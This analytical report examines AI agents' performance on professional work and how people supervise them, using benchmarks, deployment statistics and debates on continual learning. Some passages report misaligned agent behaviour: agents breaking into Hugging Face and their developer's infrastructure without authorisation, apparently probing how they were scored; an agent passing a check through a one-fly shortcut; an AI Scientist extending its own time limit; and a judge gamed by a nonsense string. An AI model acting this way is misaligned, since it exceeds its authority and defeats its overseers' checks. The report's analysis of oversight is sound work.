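People must have rejected at least 56% of the Claude Opus 4.8 projects that the judge accepted, even if the judge accepted every good one. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and agents are still bad at using 3D software.

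A critic can be useful even if it misses many faults, since each one it finds is one fewer in the finished work. A judge must be more thorough, because missing one serious fault is enough to make its verdict wrong. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers could use it to compare versions. Using it as a training reward would be risky, because it would have rewarded agents for work that only looks finished.

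### Longer projects were not harder

When the center grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professionals had taken, it found that the agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. The compounding-error model and METR's time horizons both imply that success rates should fall on longer jobs. The agents could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a trained person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that takes people hours.

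The kind of work mattered more than its length, so an employer can't assume that short jobs are safer to delegate. This limits what we can infer from time horizons about office work in general, although the measurements are rough because the freelancers reported their own hours. The result doesn't refute the compounding-error formula, which concerns an agent's own steps. A project that takes a person ten hours may take an agent few steps if it can write code for most of it.

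### Banking, consulting and law

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) published 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, with 160 from each field. The agent receives a request and a workspace of files, and produces something like a financial analysis or a legal memo, as described in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which also uses these tasks.

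*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces, including reviewing contracts, valuing companies in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey data. Most require a written answer, and the rest require the agent to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A grader checks the agent's work against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

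Eight agents took the test at its launch in January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing 24.0% of tasks at the first attempt. These scores are hard to compare with those on the public leaderboard, which uses each model's maximum reasoning effort and a newer set of tools.

Extra attempts help only if an agent's results on the same task vary. If the agent had the same 24% chance of success on every task and attempts were independent, a lawyer who asked for eight drafts would get at least one usable draft 89% of the time. If it always succeeded on the same 24% of tasks and failed the rest, the other seven drafts would be a waste of money. The Remote Labor Index scores one piece of work per project, so it can't show whether agents are unreliable, as Sehwag argues, or unable to do most of the projects.

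The all-or-nothing score also doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to passing. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports both a pass rate and a score for another set of professional tasks, drawn from 55 sub-industries. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the tasks and scored 63.2% overall. If a pass earns full marks, the tasks it failed earned about 40% on average, similar to Claude Opus 4.8's failed tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

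Results depend on the choice of tasks as much as on the scoring. Epoch AI points out that GDPval, OpenAI's test of work products from 44 occupations, mostly requires ordinary office files. Mazeika and colleagues note that models were already near human parity on GDPval's tasks in 2025, when no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the projects in their own test. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on a model, describes GDPval as a test of the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as a test of persistence across many files and applications. An agent can therefore write a good report when given the right material but be unable to find that material itself.

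### Two unpublished research questions

Some assignments have no known answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors, who knew what a good answer would look like, graded the results.

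The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. They lacked the judgement to decide which experiments would answer those questions and whether the results were convincing. Unreliable tool use doesn't explain the lack of progress, since the agents completed the work that depended on tools.

Weak training signals are one plausible reason the agents chose poor experiments. A developer can check automatically whether an experiment runs, but an expert may need days to decide whether it was worth running. The agents may also have lacked knowledge, since they started from nothing, while the original researchers had presumably spent months learning what did and didn't work. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could give some agents the researchers' notes on failed attempts. The main problem would be lack of context if those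 agents did much better, and poor judgement if they still chose poor experiments.

The trial also used only two papers, and an agent that could answer half of such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The graders knew their own solutions and may have undervalued a different approach. The trial is better evidence that an agent's engineering ability and research judgement can differ than of how often agents fail at research.

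### Half a million lines of code

The port of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, had a very different outcome. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among four copies of the project and ran 16 Claude agents on each. In about two days, the 64 agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust. Every commit (a saved set of changes) first went through two reviews intended to find faults. The new program did not compile at first, and the agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

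The port took 11 days, and Sumner supervised it for most of them. In passages that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says that he read the agents' outputs by hand and, when he found a problem, told Claude to change the loop that controlled the agents. Because he corrected the process instead of individual lines of code, one correction could improve the work of all 64 agents. This is much more efficient than approving each action, but the agents still needed somebody to notice that their instructions were producing bad code.

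The job suited agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and a test suite with a million checks worked for both languages. The compiler also listed errors for the agents to fix. Few companies have a comparable way to test whether a marketing plan is right.

Sumner is reporting on his own work, and his employer sells the model. Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found signs that it used the new version of Bun. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the port, but not Sumner's statement that hardly anyone noticed the change. One success also can't show how often similar projects fail, because companies have little reason to publicize the ports they abandoned.

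### Work inside an organization

Trials based on freelance projects and ports leave out much of what an employee knows about an organization. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to include this knowledge by testing agents on its own regular work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require an agent to gather context as well as use tools. They judged the results by the standards they apply to people's work.

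The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch then tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the standard for an employee.

Claude Fable 5.2 also completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The two results are only loosely comparable, because completing some projects acceptably is easier than performing like an employee across a range of tasks. Still, missing context probably contributes to the difference. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects whose briefs contained enough information to finish the job. At Epoch, agents had to find out more for themselves, and some of what a colleague knows may never have been written down. Better search tools would help agents find the written information, and learning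 on the job would help them pick up the rest.

### What makes a job easier to delegate

The four kinds of work differ in how easily someone can check the result, how much the instructions leave out, and how much harm a mistake does.

| Work | Checking | Unstated context | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Cheap: automatic tests and a compiler | Little, since the old program defines the new one | Easy before release, harder once people use it |
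| Freelance projects | A person has to open and inspect the files | Little, because the briefs are sufficient | Easy: the client rejects the work and loses time |
| Research questions | Needs experts in the subject | Much, including what has already failed | Easy before publication |
| Epoch's tasks | Needs colleagues who know the work | Much, including how the organization works | Mostly easy while the work is a draft |

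Agents did best where the work was easy to check and the instructions were complete. Easy checking helps because developers can train agents on such work and agents can test their own results while doing it. But the trials used different models, budgets and standards of success, so it's unclear from these four cases which condition matters most.

The four trials provide even less evidence about mistakes that are hard to undo, because in all of them a person could throw away a bad result before it did much damage. An agent whose work is accepted 41% of the time may be useful to a designer, who can discard the rest, but not to a refund desk, where mistakes are harder to undo.

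The Remote Labor Index also shows that agents can fail for reasons unrelated to learning on the job. Each project stands alone, so an agent needs no memory of earlier clients, yet even the best one failed 58.7% of the time. Learning may still matter, since the freelancers who supplied the projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and much of their skill must have come from earlier jobs. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, where remembering earlier corrections would help most.

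A fairer test of learning would give an agent ten projects for the same client, with the client's comments after each, and compare it with an agent that starts afresh every time. The *Continual Learning Exam* links its assignments in this way but doesn't include the comparison. Epoch's regular tasks would suit this experiment because the same people request similar work again and can say whether the agent has stopped making the mistakes they pointed out.

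## Records and incidents from deployed agents

The agents in the trials worked alone, and people judged only the finished result. A deployed agent usually has a user available to approve its actions, interrupt it or answer its questions. Records from these deployments show how often people step in and why.

### How people supervise a coding agent

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that other companies had built on its models. A turn in a Claude Code session starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the very longest turns got longer between October 2025 and January 2026, as the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

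As users gained experience, they required manual approval less often but interrupted the agent more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If interruptions were independent, a new user would interrupt a ten-turn session at least once about 40% of the time, and an experienced user 61% of the time.

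Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent instead of approving each action. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse. This explanation is plausible, but other factors could contribute. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more help. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting that changes this. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

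Among agents that other companies had built, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. These figures are upper limits, since Claude classified the calls and sometimes mistakenly inferred human involvement. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so the study provides little evidence about refund desks.

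### Why agents and users stop the work

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
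| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

About 71% of the agent's stops were requests for a decision, a clarification, access or permission. Better tool use would prevent few of these requests, but continual learning might prevent more, since an agent that remembered which approach a user preferred last time would not need to ask again.

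The most common reason for interrupting an agent, to supply missing context or a correction, accounts for almost a third of interruptions. The agent may have lost context that the user explained last week, or nobody may ever have provided it. A correction may follow a bad tool call or a bad plan. These interruptions could therefore come from any of the three technical obstacles or from none of them, and the published categories don't separate these causes. At least 19% of interruptions don't indicate a mistake, because the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed the requirements.

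On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually using abilities the models already had. It also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

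The staff figures don't show that any autonomy went unused, because interventions would also fall if the model improved and users had less to correct. The steady growth in long turns is better evidence, but Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and a changing mix of people and tasks could also produce a smooth rise. To test this directly, researchers could take sessions that users had interrupted, restore a copy of the files, and let the agent continue without the interruption. If the agent did just as well, the interruptions were unnecessary.

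Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the work without needing corrections, so about a quarter of the sessions on these tasks still did not meet that standard. Claude judged the sessions, and the users worked for Anthropic, so other employers might get worse results.

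Human interventions can also make things worse. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result does not show that the models have better judgment in general. Even in these cases, the judge rated the researcher's choice above Mythos Preview's more than a third of the time.

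### OpenAI's two measures

OpenAI has published two measures of how often its agents need help with research work. The first appeared in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An automatic classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

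The second came in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which counts the tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These measures have different denominators. The September figure is a share of successful tasks, while the November figures are shares of all tasks with a known outcome or an estimated one. If S is the share of tasks that succeed with or without help, and q is the share of those successes that involved an intervention, then the share that succeed without help is

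A = S × (1 − q)

When more than half of successes involve an intervention, the unassisted success rate is less than half the overall success rate. Even if every long task had eventually succeeded, fewer than half would have done so without help, which is consistent with the 13% for March. If half of all successes still involved an intervention in October, an unassisted rate of 35% would imply that 70% of long tasks eventually succeeded. OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of a trend.

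The rise from March to October comes from a single series, but better models may not explain all of it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could affect the results because success varies greatly between kinds of work. The next table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the categories may overlap.

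| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, since the September report found that use of agents for monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January. The November report gives separate figures for each range of task lengths, but the mix of work within a range could still have changed.

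The low score for serving code is surprising, because software suits both reinforcement training and automatic checking. Serving code may score low because code for a live system has to meet requirements that its tests don't cover. Task lengths may also differ greatly between categories, and a fair comparison would have to hold length constant.

Agents have already replaced human help in some areas. OpenAI says that several teams held sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. In an internal poll that Infobae mentions, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But researchers complained of poor-quality output that needs close review, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort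 to correct.

### A less favorable reading

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks, and that the gap between forecasts and real work grew from June to October.

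Part of the gap comes from METR and OpenAI measuring time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert might do the same work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time an experienced researcher would need, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take more than two hours on METR's scale. The remaining gap would still be about threefold.

The company's records may also understate what agents can do. An attempt may not count as unassisted if a researcher steps in out of impatience, and Claude Code's users often interrupted for reasons unrelated to mistakes. The 16-minute figure is therefore a poor estimate of ability, but it is a useful guide to current practice for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone and needs it to finish four jobs in five.

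Agents can speed up research a great deal without working alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that by the end of the period most of the speedup came from AI. People still controlled the research and used the models largely as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

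Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### What checking costs

A 35% success rate can be worth having if checking is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent completes it alone with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure by hand, the expected human time is

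E = c + (1 − p) × T

For a six-hour task with a success rate p of 35% and one hour of checking, the expected time E is 1 + 0.65 × 6, or 4.9 hours, so delegation saves 1.1 hours. At March's success rate of 13%, E would have been 6.2 hours, longer than doing the task by hand. Delegation saves time only when the checking time c is less than p times the task length T, which is 2.1 hours at the 35% rate.

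The calculation so far assumes that the check finds every failure. Let m be the share of failures that the reviewer misses, and D the hours each missed failure costs later:

E = c + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × T + m × D]

If the reviewer misses 20% of failures and each missed failure takes 20 hours to fix, E rises to about 6.7 hours, and delegation wastes time. With the other numbers unchanged, delegation breaks even when a missed failure takes about 14.5 hours to fix. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes people make when they do the work themselves, which would make delegation look better.

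Repairing failed work can make delegation much more attractive. If fixing a failed attempt takes three hours instead of six, and the reviewer misses nothing, the expected time falls to about three hours. Correcting an agent along the way may save even more. Intervening may therefore be efficient, even though it counts against the agent's autonomy.

As agents produce more, checking takes up a larger share of people's time. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day in October. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking it would have about ten and a half minutes per hour of work.

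The same problem affects code review. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned in June that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, review had already become the bottleneck, in line with Amdahl's law. Under that law, the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing takes 60% of the time needed to deliver a change and review takes 40%, even instant writing makes delivery only 2.5 times as fast.

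Automatic review can take over some of this work. Anthropic's automatic reviewer reads every proposed change, and a retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that escaped existing checks and caused past incidents on the company's website. If it also caught a third of the failures that the human reviewer misses in the six-hour example, m would fall from 20% to about 13%, and the expected time would fall from 6.7 hours to 6.1, still slightly longer than doing the task by hand. False alarms would take up more of people's time, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises them.

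### When a supervisor cannot see the mistake

People often can't supervise an agent well even when they try. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research organization Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that supervisors can step in at the right time only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and are able to direct it. In their view, developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to decide when to intervene.

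In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

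Another possible error was even harder to see. To classify a fly's leg movements, an agent had to combine files from two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If the agent overlooked the difference, every label would be off by one video frame, but the program would run without errors and the graph would look normal. In the cost calculation, m can therefore be high even for an expert with plenty of time.

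Reading the full record can be impractical. In a test that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east, producing a log of 7,230 words. A supervisor who reads such a log live also has to understand it before the agent's next action. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simpler check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for opposite movements before trusting the rest of the analysis. This check works only for someone who knows which sign to look for.

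Users may also approve agents' permission requests without checking them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless and users may have refused the dangerous ones. But Willison expects constant requests to lead to the rubber-stamping that Feng and colleagues warn of. He considers Anthropic's "auto mode", which spares users these requests, a better solution, although by the figures he discusses it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

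Better agents may make this problem worse. Passi and Singh point out that people become complacent when an agent is nearly always right, so they are less likely to notice the rare failure. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that many of them keep watching. However, its data don't include the mistakes users missed.

Passi and Singh warn that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give supervisors the time, training and authority to act on what they find. The fieldwork shows how supervision can fail in one kind of laboratory, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

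### Competent agents acting without permission

Agents would still need some supervision even if they rarely made mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The Indian Express mentions several other prominent hacking incidents involving agents that year.

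These agents failed because they did something difficult that nobody had authorized, not because they used their tools badly, and more skill would have made them more dangerous.

OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, OpenAI further restricted work on its new model Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by another 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, and this shift offset about 85% of the decline.

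Weak training signals may have contributed to the break-in. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, which resembles the reward hacking that faulty scores can encourage. Passi and Singh describe a similar, older case in which Sakana AI's research system, the AI Scientist, ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. Neither case shows what in the training caused the behavior.

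An outsider can also make an agent exceed its authority, as in OpenAI's example of a message demanding a $1,000 refund. Willison worries less about accidental damage than about prompt injection, in which someone hides such instructions in other material the agent reads.

Most of what agents do is easy to undo. On Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the sample of almost a million calls, that is still about 8,000 such actions, though some may have taken place in simulations.

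## What practitioners report and researchers argue

Records from deployed agents come mostly from AI companies and programmers. Surveys and interviews cover a wider range of businesses, and researchers can use them to ask why people restrict their agents, though the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Surveys of people who build and use agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and its main results cover 86 systems that were in use or on trial.

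One survey question was how many steps an agent can take "until user input is required". Of the 60 people who answered, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said four or fewer. The margin of error is about 12 points because so few people answered. Pan and colleagues describe this input as human intervention, but the survey defined the user as whoever the system serves, which could be a customer or another program, so the figures mix supervision with ordinary conversation. By that definition, the agent handling Mei Davis's refund needs user input when she chooses between the return and the exchange, and again when she says yes, even if nobody supervises it.

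The builders also reported which methods gave them confidence in their system's output. Human checks were named by 74%, models that judge the output by 52%, and rules by 42%. Only 31 people answered this question, and they could choose several methods, so the result doesn't show that people do most of the checking. The human category also included attempts to break the system, which a team might make only before release.

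Participants came largely from events about agents, an online course and the researchers' networks, and they answered before the leading models of 2026 existed. No comparable survey seems to exist for 2026.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why firms limit their agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Teams also restricted what an agent could do. One agent that investigates faults, for example, writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. When asked about reliability, seven teams described gaps in their tests, five described errors that grew with task complexity, and five had trouble fitting agents into old systems and compliance rules. Testing is hard partly because the results come late. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may show up only as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

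Fourteen of these 20 teams used models as supplied, and only one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. The teams said such training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the model changed. A new model can also break a working harness, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes these restrictions to models' not yet being reliable enough to work for long on their own. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain as a deliberate design choice. The survey can't settle this, because a firm that restricts its agent doesn't see what the agent would have done without the restriction.

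Later interviews suggest that much of the supervision happens before an agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers restricted the agent and planned the job with it in advance, then watched it work and reviewed its code. Because reviewing was difficult, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky because tests can be wrong.

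Other surveys provide weaker evidence. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 32 of 33 respondents at a software organization said their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands. The question did not cover whether respondents used these abilities or who approved the actions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a Dynatrace survey in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it benefits from a high figure, and "verified" could mean anything from a glance to a full check.

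### The case for a new way of learning

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes spending more than 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the AI models five out of ten. The tasks were short and involved only text, so neither tool use nor the length of the work explains the rating. He thinks the models did no better because, unlike his human editors, they don't improve with practice.

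He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and keep making small improvements. He claims that written instructions can't replace this, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and handing the next student notes on what went wrong. In the notation for continual learning, he believes that the stored text s cannot replace the weights θ. He also thinks building a training environment for every small part of a job is impractical.

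The claim about instructions is the most doubtful, because whether it holds depends on the job. Someone can write down the rule about leaking bottles in full, but written instructions would probably leave out much of a person's sense of which clip will interest an audience.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a separate training process for every such task would cost more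 than it saved.

The example is more convincing than the argument about spending. Teaching a model once what millions of customers need would be efficient even if the model could learn on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. The companies' purchases are therefore weak evidence about when models will learn from experience.

Karpathy said in an October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents could not yet replace an intern because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer and didn't remember what people told them. He believes that people turn the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain while they sleep, and that models have no equivalent. He suggested that a model might review what had happened, generate practice material from it, and train a small addition to its weights, perhaps a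 separate LoRA for each person.

He was just as critical of giving one score to a whole attempt, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. He doesn't trust marks from a judging model either, and described a model in training that got perfect marks in mathematics by outputting the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but other strings will still get high marks. He also doubts that models can simply practice on material they write themselves, because their outputs are too alike. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

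Later experiments support only part of this criticism. The outcome reward alone produced most of the improvement in the TRACE experiments, and self-distillation worked well in short runs when outside examples or feedback guided it. Neither result shows what happens over months of unattended learning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants a more radical change. As Patel summarized his position in the interview, animals make sense of the world from what they perceive, without labels, and an AI should learn the same way instead of beginning with vast amounts of training. Karpathy disputes that natural intelligence works like this. He points out that a newborn zebra runs within minutes, so evolution must have built in much of what it needs, and he considers training on internet text a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel replied on Sutton's behalf that evolution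 mainly gives animals a way to acquire knowledge, rather than knowledge itself. If Sutton is right, adding memory to a language model will not be enough.

To refute the case for a new way of learning, an agent with frozen weights would have to work for one client for six months and improve as much as a new employee, with only notes and corrections to learn from. In the memory experiments, the gains were much smaller or came from repeating the same tasks.

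### Whether existing methods could be enough

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June essay but denied that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same, using feedback from colleagues and its own checks. He thinks this works worse for models because they can't judge their own work reliably, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks, and because they learn less from each experience. Both are differences of degree, so steady improvement could remove them.

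The CLaaS experiment is encouraging about how much a model can learn from each experience, but it relied on a trustworthy grader, so it didn't test whether a model can judge its own work. There is little public evidence on how quickly learning efficiency is improving, because the companies that could measure it best don't publish the figures.

Greenblatt thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had yet made this easy. Developers could also specialize models in layers, for example by training one for legal work, then for one country's law, then for one firm. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed objected that all this training has to be repeated for each new model. Specialization would make more sense if general models improved more slowly.

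Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued first that developers could solve continual learning and later that they might manage without it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him in August 2025 as saying that some evidence suggested continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that deployed agents still had fixed weights and did not learn continuously. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he argued that continual learning might not be necessary, because broad training, reinforcement learning that carries over to new tasks, and a context of a million tokens might be enough. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* observes that he mostly stood by his predictions of very rapid progress.

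A context of a million tokens would hold fewer than eight attempts at a task if each took 131,000 tokens, as in the software training that Zhang describes. An agent that worked for a client for months would have to summarize most of its history or look it up, and either method can fail. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement after summarizing a session, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

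Researchers also disagree about whether larger models alone will solve the problem. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is more skeptical and says current methods still need people to prepare the training data. No system has shown that it can gather its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and add what it learns without overwriting the rest. Liu was commenting partly on Google's Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Google had tested it on models with at most 1.3 billion weights.

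If stronger models learned no more from feedback on the job than weaker ones, that would count against relying on existing methods. The results so far are mixed. The stronger model gained more than the weaker one in the banking test but gained almost nothing in the code-repair test.

### Limits other than learning

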